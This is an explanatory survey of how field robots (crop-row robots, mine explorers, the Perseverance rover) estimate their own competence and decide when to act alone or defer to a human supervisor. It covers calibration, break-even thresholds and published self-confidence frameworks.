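# How Field Robots Judge Their Own Competence and Decide When to Act Unsupervised

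## Field robots, their supervisors and what confidence means

A field robot works outdoors or underground, in surroundings not built for it. Field robots measure crops, count trees, search mines and drive across Mars. The ground and weather change, and the supervisor, the person responsible for the robot at work, is often far away or busy with other machines. Eventually the robot reaches a place where it might fail, and the robot or a person must decide whether it continues alone, stops or calls for help. Self-assessment covers methods a robot uses to estimate how likely it is to do a task acceptably, before, during or after the attempt. The estimate is useful if it is roughly right and the people who receive it can act on it. Many of them are expert users, such as rover operators, farmers and agronomists, who know the task or the machine in depth.

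Engineers can arrange a factory around a robot until surprises are rare, but they cannot do this outdoors. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), robots need autonomy because designers cannot list every situation beforehand and people cannot stand by to resolve each one. Much of the difficulty outdoors comes from traversability, which is how safely and easily a given robot can cross a given piece of ground. A ditch that stops a small wheeled robot may be easy for a legged one to cross.

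In June 2026, 21 teams brought ground robots to a military training area in Switzerland for the European Land Robot Trial. According to *ELROB 2026* (2026), an account by the organiser, Fraunhofer FKIE, the judges saw substantial progress in autonomy, but many systems had trouble in woods, in narrow passages and around moving obstacles, and no complete system handled everything convincingly.

### Three robots at work

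TerraSentia is a small wheeled robot that drives between rows of corn, under the leaves, where satellite positioning becomes unreliable. In *LeCropFollow*, Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues (2026) sent one down a 74.6 m row twelve times with a new steering method. It collided 5.1 times per run on average, and each time a person put it back in the middle of the row. A more informative test used an 8.7 m stretch where plants were missing on one side. The new method crossed it without a collision in 14 of 15 runs, compared with 1 of 15 for an older method, CropFollow++.

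Both methods start from the same camera software, which produces a heatmap of where the left row, the right row and their vanishing point probably lie. The heatmap has sharp peaks in a tidy row, but the peaks spread out in a gap. CropFollow++ keeps only the highest point of each peak and discards the spread, so its controller follows an uncertain estimate exactly as it would a clear one, with what Tommaselli and colleagues call "unwarranted confidence". The new method passes the whole heatmap to a planner that looks several steps ahead. Without the planner, the new method did worst of all, even though it still used the whole heatmap.

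The tunnel case comes from the Subterranean Challenge, in which the US defence research agency DARPA had teams send robots underground to find objects. *CERBERUS* (2022), one entrant's account, reports that the tunnel round took place in a research mine in Pittsburgh in August 2019. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes the problems another team, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, had there. A tracked robot found a mobile phone, but its height estimate had drifted by 10 m over 200 m of driving, and the team needed ten tries to report the phone. In a later run, a robot lost the radio signal in a side tunnel and stopped because no new command could reach it. In the last run, a tracked robot got stuck in a small pool of water that none of its sensors could detect, so no confidence score computed from those sensors could have warned of it. The operator did about 90%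 of the driving, and the team found the fully autonomous mode a hindrance because it kept working against the operator's decisions.

Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover, has nobody within reach. A signal takes up to 24 minutes each way (Semafor, *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover*, 2026), so a question and its answer can take 48. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each day's activities, but the rover drives on its own, checking up to 15 m ahead for hazards (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, 2025). Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, count over 90% of its 42 km of driving as autonomous. In their breakdown by driving mode, the rover covered 75% of the distance in the mode where it steers round obstacles by itself and 23% in a mode where it follows the path sent from Earth, so the 90% figure evidently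 uses a broader definition of autonomy.

These two figures, 90% by hand in the mine and 90% alone on Mars, don't measure the two robots' competence, because people could and did take over in the mine, while nobody can drive Perseverance with a joystick. Perseverance's planners also choose much of its ground beforehand.

### What a supervisor can do

A robot's level of autonomy is how much it may do without approval or supervision. For robots with a remote operator, *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four points on a continuum. In direct teleoperation, the person steers and the robot only sends back sensor data. Safeguarded teleoperation adds a check that blocks dangerous commands. Under shared control, the person gives a direction and the robot works out the motion. Under supervised autonomy, the robot drives while the person sets goals and deals with exceptions.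 Self-assessment matters most at the point where the robot itself decides when to hand control back. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) places that point at L3 on a scale from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy in all conditions). Its example is a surgical robot that sutures a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

A robot's level of autonomy can change during a job. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of robots, each robot acts alone whenever possible. When it needs help, it drops to a lower level, and if necessary an operator steers it directly. Each level is therefore a temporary permission that someone or something has to grant.

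Some supervisors watch the robot continuously. In *Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing* (2026), a robot on wheeled legs drove fully autonomously along the rows of a British vineyard, with an operator present only to intervene for safety. The legged robots in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) operated alone for more than 80% of their distance, or 90% of their mission time. Their safety operator intervened often but briefly, mostly for less than 20 seconds or 5 m, when the software could not find a path or make progress. Constant watching can catch failures that the robot's software misses, but it requires one person per robot, which removes much of the reason for using robots.

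Supervisors can instead turn to other work and answer alerts or reports as they come in. Team CERBERUS worked roughly this way underground. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), a single supervisor gave each robot an area and a time budget, let it go out of radio range, and read its reports when it came back. The supervisor still had too little attention left to think about where the robots should drop their radio relays. Alerts also need a working link. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) documents a run in which a legged robot lost contact after 600 seconds and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 messages about its finds still unsent.

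When a supervisor can't answer a robot in time, they have to apply their judgement beforehand, through the robot's instructions. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) lists settings that rover operators choose before a drive, including no-go zones, maximum wheel slip, time limits and motor current limits. Operators also outline the route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

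### Competence, confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

A robot's competence is its actual likelihood of doing a given task acceptably in given conditions. Its confidence is its own estimate of that likelihood, or of whether one particular prediction is right. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues call competence "proficiency" and say it depends on the probability and extent of success, the time allowed, the range of environmental conditions, and the standard that applies in the context. The standard matters because five collisions per row may be tolerable in a research trial but ruinous for a grower who has to sell the corn.

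A robot's confidence can fail to match its competence for ordinary reasons. *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019) describes legged robots whose long missions in the same Pittsburgh mine all ended in a fall, on gravel, on a slippery surface or in a dip. The software that chose their paths rated ground by its slope, which is a poor indicator of gravel, and it "tended to be overconfident".

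Confidence scores can be judged on two properties, calibration and ranking. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed success rate. For example, about 90% of the crossings to which a robot gives a 90% chance should succeed. Ranking is whether the attempts more likely to fail get lower confidence than the rest. One common way to examine it is an accuracy-rejection curve, which appears in Norton and colleagues' catalogue of metrics. The tester removes the least confident cases step by step and checks whether accuracy on the remainder rises. A score can have either property without the other, as the arithmetic below will show.

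Uncertainty has two sources. One is chance. A loose stone may or may not roll under a wheel, and the robot can't be sure which will happen even after driving over a thousand others. The other is ignorance, which information can reduce. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), who work on fast off-road driving, separate uncertainty about the map, such as what is behind a bush, from uncertainty about the cost of crossing what the map shows. A second look from another angle may resolve uncertainty about the map, but reducing uncertainty about the cost may require more driving experience on that sort of ground. A robot that reports only a single percentage doesn't tell its supervisor whether to wait, look again or keep off.

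The planner usually needs one number per patch of ground, so the software has to reduce a range of possible costs to a single value. Triest and colleagues note that designers commonly use either the average or the "conditional value-at-risk", which is the average of only the worst outcomes. The choice matters where a patch is probably fine but occasionally terrible. In their tests on a real vehicle, estimating risk and filling in the unseen parts of the map together led to 80% fewer navigation errors and slightly faster driving. Because this result comes from using both methods, it does not show how much the risk estimate contributed.

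A robot's ignorance is most dangerous when nothing signals it, as can happen under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those it now meets. A confidence score that was well calibrated in the old conditions may be badly wrong in the new ones. Tommaselli and colleagues found that the older crop-row methods did noticeably worse in their uneven, leafy late-season field than in the original publications. People also misjudge new conditions. Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that Mars rovers had crossed before. The ground was far looser, and repeated drives ended early because the wheels slipped.

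Averages can hide a shift. Perseverance measures its own motion by tracking visible features from image to image, and this has worked 99.83% of the time over the whole mission. Near the top of the crater rim, the rover crossed 75 m of ground with so few visible features that the method failed 34 times. Maimone and colleagues found that this stretch accounts for 42% of all such failures in the mission, though it is less than 0.2% of the distance driven. A confidence score of 99.83% would have been perfectly calibrated for the mission as a whole but useless on that stretch.

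### When a call is worth its cost

A robot defers when it stops, takes a safe fallback or asks a person instead of acting alone. Coverage is the share of cases in which it acts alone. KnowNo, a method for choosing a robot's next step, is one example of deferral. It uses a set of held-out examples to work out which candidate steps remain plausible, and the robot asks for help if there is more than one. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that KnowNo's statistical guarantee applies only to the choice of step, and only in scenarios like those in the examples. The guarantee does not cover failures in carrying out the right step, such as wheel slip.

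Field trials often publish something close to coverage. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026), on a legged robot on Mount Etna, gives the fraction of mission time without human input. Such figures count every rescue by a human, whether or not the robot had any sign of trouble. *FLINT* (2026) separates brief corrections, made while the robot's reading of the ground was right, from takeovers after the robot had misjudged the ground and, for example, headed for a hazard. The method with the highest autonomy rate reached 99.0%, but that rate alone doesn't show which kind of intervention made up the other 1%. A robot can also raise its coverage by calling for help less often, so coverage means little without the failure rate among the cases the robot handled itself.

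How often should it call, then? Let *p* be the probability that the robot fails if it acts alone, *F* the cost of a failure and *H* the cost of a call, in the same unit. Acting alone costs *p* × *F* on average. Calling costs *H* whatever would have happened. So the robot should act alone when

*p* × *F* < *H*, which is the same as *p* < *H*/*F*.

Suppose a call takes 5 minutes and a failure, say a robot wedged between corn stalks at the far end of a field, takes 120 minutes to put right. The threshold is 5/120, or about 4.2%. If a failure cost only 20 minutes the threshold would be 25%, and if it could end a Mars mission the threshold would be close to zero even though calls are dear. (The rule assumes that the call settles the matter; unreliable help raises the threshold.)

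Suppose the robot reports a 2% risk on ground where the true risk is 10%. It calculates an expected loss of 2.4 minutes from acting alone, less than the 5 minutes a call would take, so it goes ahead. The true expected loss is 12 minutes. The opposite error wastes less time. A robot that reports 10% when the true risk is 2% spends 5 minutes on a call to avoid an expected loss of 2.4. *I Move Therefore I Learn* (de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar asymmetry to score traversability software, because a robot that mistakes bad terrain for good may end up damaged or stuck. Some errors make no difference, such as reporting 1% when the true risk is 4%, because the robot still makes the right decision.

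An example using the same numbers shows why calibration and ranking are both needed. Of 1,000 crossings, 900 are easy, with a true failure risk of 1%, and 100 are hard, with a risk of 10%. Three robots drive equally well but have different confidence scores, and all apply the 4.2% threshold.

| Confidence score | Risk reported, easy | Risk reported, hard | Calls | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
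| Calibrated, no ranking | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0 | 2,280 min |
| Good ranking, badly calibrated | 0.2% | 2% | 0 | 2,280 min |
| Calibrated and good ranking | 1% | 10% | 100 | 1,580 min |

The robot that gives every crossing the average risk of 1.9% is calibrated, but it never calls its supervisor. No threshold would make it call only for the riskier crossings, because it scores them all the same. The robot that understates every risk fivefold never calls either, but it ranks the crossings correctly, so its supervisor can correct for the error by lowering the threshold to about 0.8%. To do that, someone has to know from earlier outcomes on similar ground that the factor is five. After a distribution shift, the factor may be different, or the ranking may be wrong too.

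The break-even rule is simple enough that few people would dispute it, but people disagree about *p* and about what to trust when nobody knows *p* well. Should permission to act alone come from the robot's self-assessment, its record on similar tasks, a separate alarm that monitors it, limits that people set in advance, or a person who decides each doubtful case?

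## The first view: the robot assesses its own competence

The main argument for letting self-assessment decide whether a robot acts alone is that its onboard software is the most likely to be able to estimate the risk of a crossing in time to act on it. When the robot reaches doubtful ground, its computer has the latest sensor readings, the planned route, and a model that predicts how the wheels will respond. Nobody else has this information at that moment. The supervisor may have only a video feed or, if the robot is on Mars, nothing until minutes later.

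Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that people also misjudge robots, because they quickly infer ability from what they see, as they do with one another, and robots often succeed and fail in ways no human would. Engineers already rely on some software that reports its own error. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating quantities such as position from noisy measurements, also calculates how far off its estimate is likely to be. Engineers can check that margin against simulations and real sensor data. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) want a similar self-assessment for whole tasks.

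### Switching modes on self-confidence

An early proposal came from a German project on teams of lunar robots. Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, wanted a few supervisors to manage several robots, so each robot had to recognise when to hand over control. Their rule uses two numbers between 0 and 1. Self-confidence, κ, is the robot's running estimate of its chance of completing the task. Trust, τ, reflects how reliably it has done that task so far. The robot may act alone only while

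κ > 1 − τ.

When trust is 0, the supervisor always drives, and when it is 1, the robot is fully autonomous. Between those values, the robot works alone until its self-confidence falls below the threshold, then asks for help. Trust stays fixed during a task, while self-confidence can change from moment to moment.

A new robot has a short record, so Roehr and Shi calculate trust by blending its success rate with a starting value. Suppose the starting value is 0.5, the designers want 100 runs before they rely on the record alone, and the robot has done 50, of which 90% succeeded. The record gets half the weight, and trust is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The robot keeps control as long as its self-confidence is above 0.3. For a driving task, self-confidence would fall if the planner found no path to the next waypoint or the robot could not follow its path.

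If κ really is a probability of success, this rule lets the robot continue with a 31% chance of succeeding. If a call takes 5 minutes and a failure loses 120, the robot should call whenever that chance is below about 96%. The rule ignores how much time a call or a failure takes, and it gives a robot with a good record more freedom to continue just when its current readings suggest that the record no longer applies. Roehr and Shi acknowledge a related gap in their trust value, which counts failures but ignores how serious they are.

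They tested the scheme only in simulation. Random events lowered the robot's self-confidence from its usual level above 0.9, and a simulated supervisor took about a minute to help and failed one time in ten. How a real robot should calculate κ remained largely an open question.

### Five parts of a robot's confidence

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a much more detailed attempt to calculate a robot's self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues explain it with the example of a truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network before a motorcycle gang catches it. The truck's software contains a model of the roads, the truck and the gang's likely movements. A planner, or "solver", uses the model to choose what to do at each junction. FaMSeC scores five parts of this process separately, because any of them can go wrong.

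Task interpretation concerns whether the robot has understood its job correctly. The software may have misread the dispatcher's preferences, or its description of the task may omit something important, such as a fuel limit. Preferences are easier to check. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether the description is complete.

Model validity is how well the model predicts what happens. The natural test is to collect records of past runs and calculate how probable they are under the model. A truck that has never driven in a town has no records, so nobody can run this test before its first delivery there.

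Solver quality is how good the robot's plan is, assuming the model is correct. On-board computers rarely have time to find the best plan, so FaMSeC compares the robot's planner with a trusted one that uses more time and computing power. Running the trusted planner on every new job would take too long, so the developers trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how well the trusted planner would do. The score ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two planners do equally well.

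A planner's quality depends on the job. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead were about as good as the trusted planner. On a network of 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead. Oddly, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored a respectable 0.83 on the larger network. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the seven- and ten-step planners looked far enough ahead to hesitate, and lost points for delaying.

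Outcome assessment estimates the likely results of a plan. Even the best possible plan can have a poor chance of success. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, a truck with an optimal plan reached its goal slightly less often than the gang caught it.

Past experience comes from earlier runs, including those of other robots, and can supply information the model lacks. For instance, if fuel becomes expensive, the gang may give up chases early or wait in ambush at a few junctions, and another company's trucks may be the first to encounter this.

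Israelsen and colleagues worked out full calculations for only two of the five, outcome assessment and solver quality. The scores also depend on one another. A low outcome score may mean that the job is hard or that the planner ran out of time before it found a decent plan, and these problems have different remedies. An outcome score is not very reliable unless the solver is good, and neither score is very reliable if the model is wrong.

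### Scoring ten simulated runs

Outcome assessment starts by running the plan many times inside the robot's model and recording a result, *z*, for each run. The user sets a target, *z*\*, which is the worst acceptable result. The software then calculates the average surplus above the target, called the upper partial moment (UPM), and the average shortfall below it, the lower partial moment (LPM). Runs on the other side of the target count as zero in each average. With the formula's steepness setting at 1, the score is

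*I*ₒ = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

It ranges from −1, when every simulated run falls short, to 1, when none does. The measure comes from finance, where analysts use it to weigh an investment's likely gains against its likely losses.

Suppose a grower wants a robot to measure at least 500 m of crop row on one battery charge. Ten simulated runs give 560, 550, 550, 540, 540, 530, 520, 510, 480 and 420 m. Eight runs exceed the target by a total of 300 m. Averaged over all ten runs, this gives an upper partial moment (UPM) of 30 m. The other two fall short by a total of 100 m, so the lower partial moment (LPM) is 10 m. The score is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5.

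If the grower raises the target to 540 m, the same ten runs score −0.71. If the target stays at 500 m but the robot gets stuck in the worst run and covers only 120 m, the score is −0.14, although eight runs in ten still succeed. A plain success rate would not show that difference, and the planner's measure of a plan's value might not either, because it averages good and bad results.

The drawback is that the score isn't a probability. Nine runs that each fall 10 m short and one that beats the target by 270 m also score 0.5, but their failure rate is 90% instead of 20%. The break-even rule for calling a supervisor requires the failure rate, which can't be recovered from the score alone. Israelsen and colleagues describe a simpler variant that ignores the margins and subtracts the chance of failure from the chance of success. It gives the grower's original ten runs 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, from which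 the 20% risk is easy to work out. This variant may be more useful for a robot that has to decide whether to call, provided that the user's target already captures what counts as a failure.

### Assessment before, during and after a task

A score calculated before a job lets the supervisor cancel or postpone the job. During the job, a forecast can become outdated within seconds if a branch falls across the path. After the job, the results can show whether the robot needs better software or hardware.

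Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA) extends the method to results that have no common unit, such as "stuck", "late" and "on time". The user ranks classes of result from worst to best and chooses the lowest acceptable one. The software then counts steps in the ranking:

ratio = Σ (*z* − *z*\* + 1) *P*(*z*) for acceptable classes ÷ Σ (*z*\* − *z*) *P*(*z*) for the rest,

where *P*(*z*) is the share of simulated runs in class *z*. The extra 1 means that a run which only just meets the target still counts in the robot's favour.

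The grower's runs could fall into four classes: one run below 450 m, one at 450–499 m, five at 500–549 m, and three at 550 m or more. If 500–549 m is the lowest acceptable class, the acceptable runs earn 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11 points and the others earn 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, a ratio of 11 to 3.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, convert this ratio to a scale from 0 to 1 and attach verbal labels. Their printed formula cannot produce a value below 0.5, but their robot did report low confidence, so the software presumably takes the logarithm of the ratio first, as Israelsen and colleagues do. If so, the grower's job scores 11/14, or 0.79. Scores of 0.75 or more are labelled "very good confidence". A supervisor who wants to be called when the risk of failure reaches 4% might not realize that this label can include a 20% risk.

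Repeating the assessment constantly would be slow. In their tests each GOA calculation took 46 seconds on average, because the software had to run a detailed simulator several times. The event-triggered version therefore repeats it only when something unexpected happens. It works as follows:

1. Before the job, the software simulates the task, reports a first score and stores the positions that it expects the robot to pass through.
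2. Once a second during the job, it compares the robot's actual position with the stored prediction. This takes about 0.003 seconds.
3. If the two disagree too much, it simulates the rest of the job from the robot's current position, stores the new predictions and reports a new score.

The comparison uses a "surprise index", which is the total probability, under the model, of all observations less likely than the one the robot actually made. An index near 1 means the observation was ordinary, and an index near 0 means it was very unlikely under the model. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 3 m along its path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the robot is actually at 2 m, the index is about 0.05. The software calculates an index for each quantity the designer chose to monitor and uses the lowest as its model-quality score. This score provides a way to calculate FaMSeC's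 model-validity factor, at least once the robot is moving.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), an earlier paper on the same algorithm, tested it on a simulated delivery task and found that the reports reflected tasks becoming easier as well as harder. This helps supervisors decide when to take control and when they can give it back.

### Sandbags and a cardboard box

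Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tested whether model quality falls when it should. They sent a small wheeled robot, first simulated and then real, across a 4 × 10 m area. In one condition the robot crossed a rough patch that its model included. In another, the model lacked the patch. In the last, an obstacle unexpectedly blocked the path. For the real robot, the rough patch was a set of sandbags and the obstacle a cardboard box. The averages over 20 runs per condition were:

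| Condition | Model quality, simulated | Model quality, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough patch in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough patch missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is right in both columns, but the unknown sandbags caused a much smaller drop than their simulated counterpart. The real tests also took place in an indoor laboratory, where cameras measured the robot's position accurately. Outdoors, a robot often has to estimate its position using its own wheels and cameras, which rough ground disturbs, so it can be harder to tell a surprising movement from a bad measurement.

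In simulation, the team also varied how low the index had to fall before it triggered a new assessment, using seven thresholds from 0 to 1. More sensitive settings used more computing time (a correlation of 0.86) and gave smaller errors in the score (−0.75). Error here means the difference from the same GOA forecast recalculated at every time step. The experiment therefore shows that occasional reassessment can stand in for constant reassessment, but it doesn't show that jobs with a score of 0.8 succeed more often than jobs with a score of 0.4.

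Each forecast used ten simulated runs, too few to estimate small risks reliably even if the model is perfect. If a job's true failure risk is 4.2%, the break-even value for the robot in the corn, ten runs will contain no failure about 65% of the time, and the robot will then report the highest possible confidence. To assess risks of that size, the software would need hundreds of runs, or a much faster simulator.

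Conlon then played the supervisor in ten demonstrations with the real robot. Each time, someone put a box in its path and the robot stopped. It fell behind its predicted position, which triggered a new assessment, and it reported "very bad confidence". Conlon steered it round the box and handed back control, whereupon it reported "very good confidence" and finished the job. The robot had no ability to drive round obstacles and always halted in front of them, so in this case the score told the supervisor why a stationary robot needed help, rather than preventing a failure. (Israelsen and Ahmed describe a trial with 255 people on whether such reports improve supervisors' decisions, which is a separate question.)

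GOA also works on aircraft. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, built it into an uncrewed aircraft and evaluated it on a surveillance mission with several targets. It detected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered to the mission. Detecting these changes is necessary, but a supervisor setting a threshold also needs to know how often missions succeed at each score.

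### Checking whether the surroundings are familiar

A robot can also check whether its surroundings are familiar before it assesses its competence in them. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes this approach, in which the robot asks a person if the surroundings are unfamiliar.

A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. The software finds the stored scene closest to the current one and calculates

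*P*(known) = exp(−*D*²/*S*²),

where *D* is the distance between the two lists. The scale, *S*, comes from a large photo collection, in which the average photo scores 0.5 when compared with its nearest neighbour. A scene at half that typical distance scores 0.84, and a scene at twice the distance scores 0.06. If the score is below a set threshold, the robot asks whether it is competent here and stores the answer with the scene. Otherwise it reuses the answer attached to the closest scene in its memory.

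Burghouts and colleagues illustrate this with images a robot recorded in an office building, where the task was to find people. In the first corridor, a person confirmed that the robot was competent, because people there stood upright in plain view. The software then recognised other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory room, chairs and desks hid people from the camera, and the person said the robot was not competent. On a second trip through the building, the robot needed no feedback in either place. They give no success rates, so this illustrates the method more than it tests it.

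Another version lets an expert state the robot's limits in words, such as "not competent in nature", before the robot has any experience. The software combines how much a scene looks like known types of place with how closely the names of those places are related to the expert's words. The estimated probability of incompetence is about 0.5 for a park, because a park looks somewhat like a forest and "forest" is closely related to "nature". It is close to zero for a computer desk.

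Checking familiarity first is a sensible guard against distribution shift. But the method's competence score is only the familiarity score, with the stored answer determining whether it is positive or negative, so a corridor almost identical to one marked "competent" scores close to 1 even if the robot misses one person in five there. Appearance can also mislead, as Perseverance's planners found at Summerland Trail.

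### When the model is wrong

Every GOA forecast comes from the robot's own model. If the model shows firm ground where the real ground is loose gravel, the simulated robots all arrive safely and the real one reports full confidence. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the skill needed to see their mistakes. FaMSeC offers some protection because a person sets the target, so the robot can't lower it, and because a poor model-validity score is a reason to doubt a confident outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues concede that this protection is limited, because most of the data behind the scores still come from the robot's own version of the task.

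The surprise index is a better answer because it compares the model's predictions with where the robot actually is. Within seconds, it can expose a forecast that no amount of further simulation would have corrected, but only after the model has made a wrong prediction. A robot that slips steadily on a long gravel slope has time to notice and stop, but the legged robots that fell in the Pittsburgh mine might not have.

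A surprise also doesn't reveal what is wrong with the model. The cardboard box in the laboratory carried a printed marker that the camera could identify, so the software added a simulated box to the model before making its new forecast. Without that correction, the new simulation would have started from the robot's current position with a clear path and predicted success again. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir note that a concrete block and a cardboard box can be the same size, though one is easier to drive over, and suggest that the supervisor could help to fill in what the sensors miss. Until someone or something has corrected the model, it seems safer to treat the surprise itself as a reason to stop or call for help, whatever the new score.

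That policy would produce many needless calls if surprises were common, and some surprises are inevitable. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) discusses how hard it is to tell a rare event from a model failure. Even under a perfect model, the index for a single measurement falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. Designers can reduce these false triggers by making the predictions vaguer, but then the check misses more real errors. In their threshold study, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir didn't let the predicted spread in position fall below 1 m. With that spread, a threshold of 0.05 triggers a new assessment only when the robot is about 2 m from its predicted position, which is half the width of their test area. They suggest a more sensitive threshold for a Mars rover than for a robot that delivers food in San Francisco, where needless delays matter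 more.

Israelsen and colleagues admit that their method can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". In these experiments the index covered only the robot's position, so it would have missed a robot flattening seedlings while following its predicted path exactly. FaMSeC also largely assumes that perception works, so it would not by itself have caught the misplaced confidence of CropFollow++. Gautam and colleagues have developed an alternative, in which designers list the assumptions behind a robot's software and check each one as the robot works. But Israelsen and colleagues expect the list for a sophisticated robot to be enormous, and the checks could take more computing than the planning itself.

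To learn whether a robot's confidence can be trusted, its operators have to compare its forecasts with what happened. Israelsen and colleagues recommend using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot that always forecasts a 90% chance of success but succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.33, whereas a forecast of 60% would have scored 0.24. The score measures only the forecasts, so a robot that drives badly can still score well if it forecasts its failures accurately. Calculating the score also requires a record of real attempts in the relevant conditions, which a robot on new ground doesn't have yet.

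## The second view: autonomy follows the robot's record

A record of past attempts can correct a robot whose model is wrong, because the record doesn't come from that model. If a robot has got stuck at the same muddy gateway on four of its last ten visits, its supervisor can expect trouble there without knowing the cause, even if the robot gets through safely in every simulated run. Many field robots cover the same rows, tracks or inspection routes for months, and their operators often log the failures anyway. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, for example, gives the average time and distance between interventions for each of its field campaigns.

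A robot's record can also include a person's judgements. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of black ice, which a robot's sensors may miss but a person may recognise. If the supervisor keeps refusing to let the robot cross an icy path alone, the robot can learn to ask for help there without any concept of ice.

### Autonomy on offer

In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) built a record of this kind for a road vehicle. At each point on a familiar route, the vehicle either offers to drive itself or leaves the driving to a person, depending on how well its camera software has detected pedestrians there before. They call this arrangement "autonomy on offer". The record counts correct detections as successes, and missed pedestrians and false detections as failures.

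A few observations can't settle the true success rate at a place, so the software keeps a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate from 0 to 1 is. After *k* successes in *n* observations, the curve's two parameters are 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. Suppose the designers require a success rate above 60%. At a new place every rate is equally plausible, so the probability of falling short is 0.6. One correct detection lowers it to 0.36 and a second to 0.22. The vehicle offers to drive if

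(cost of wrongly offering) × P(falls short) < (cost of wrongly declining) × P(does not fall short).

With equal costs, one correct detection is enough. If wrongly offering costs three times as much, the vehicle needs two.

Gurău and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which past observations to count. The first uses everything recorded nearby, so the vehicle can plan its handovers before it sets off. Planning ahead helps because, according to research they cite, a driver can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 to steady the vehicle. The second also matches the current camera image to similar earlier ones, so a night drive draws mainly on other night drives.

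They tested both on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England, where the vehicle had covered the same route eight times in six months. They predicted each drive from the other seven, so some predictions used drives that came later. A laser-based detector supplied the "correct" answers, although it sometimes missed pedestrians itself. These are the results for the older of two camera detectors, with the 60% requirement:

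| Observations used | Cost of wrongly offering | Images where the vehicle would drive | Share of those with a detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always drive | – | 100% | 43% |
| Same place | Equal | 7% | 21% |
| Same place, similar appearance | Equal | 41% | 30% |
| Same place, similar appearance | Triple | 24% | 26% |

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, is the failure rate among the cases the vehicle handles itself. Using the record clearly lowers this rate. One persistent error came from a bike rack that the newer detector always mistook for a person, the kind of local problem a record can expose. But a failure rate of 26–30% would still be far too high for a supervisor to look away, even allowing for a strict measure that counts one false detection anywhere in an image as a failure.

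The decisions also changed too often for a driver to keep up. With the newer detector and a 70% requirement, the vehicle switched between offering and declining autonomy about once per metre on average. Gurău and colleagues left this problem to later work.

### Planning with several kinds of help

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give the robot more options than driving or handing over. Their competence-aware system chooses each action together with a level of autonomy:

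| Level | Who acts | Feedback the robot can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A person performs the action | None |
| 1, verified | The robot, after a person approves | Approval or disapproval |
| 2, supervised | The robot, while a person watches | Override or no response |
| 3, unsupervised | The robot, with nobody involved | None |

The robot plans by solving a stochastic shortest path problem. The designers list the situations the robot can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and each action's cost. The planner looks for the choices that reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. Basich and colleagues add the cost of operating at each level of autonomy and the cost to the person who helps, so a robot may take a longer route to avoid a junction where it would need assistance.

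Two more components change as the robot works. The autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each situation. The feedback profile holds the robot's estimates of how the person will respond, which it updates after every approval, refusal or override. If a neighbouring level looks more efficient but isn't yet in the autonomy profile, the robot has to ask a person to add it. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration".

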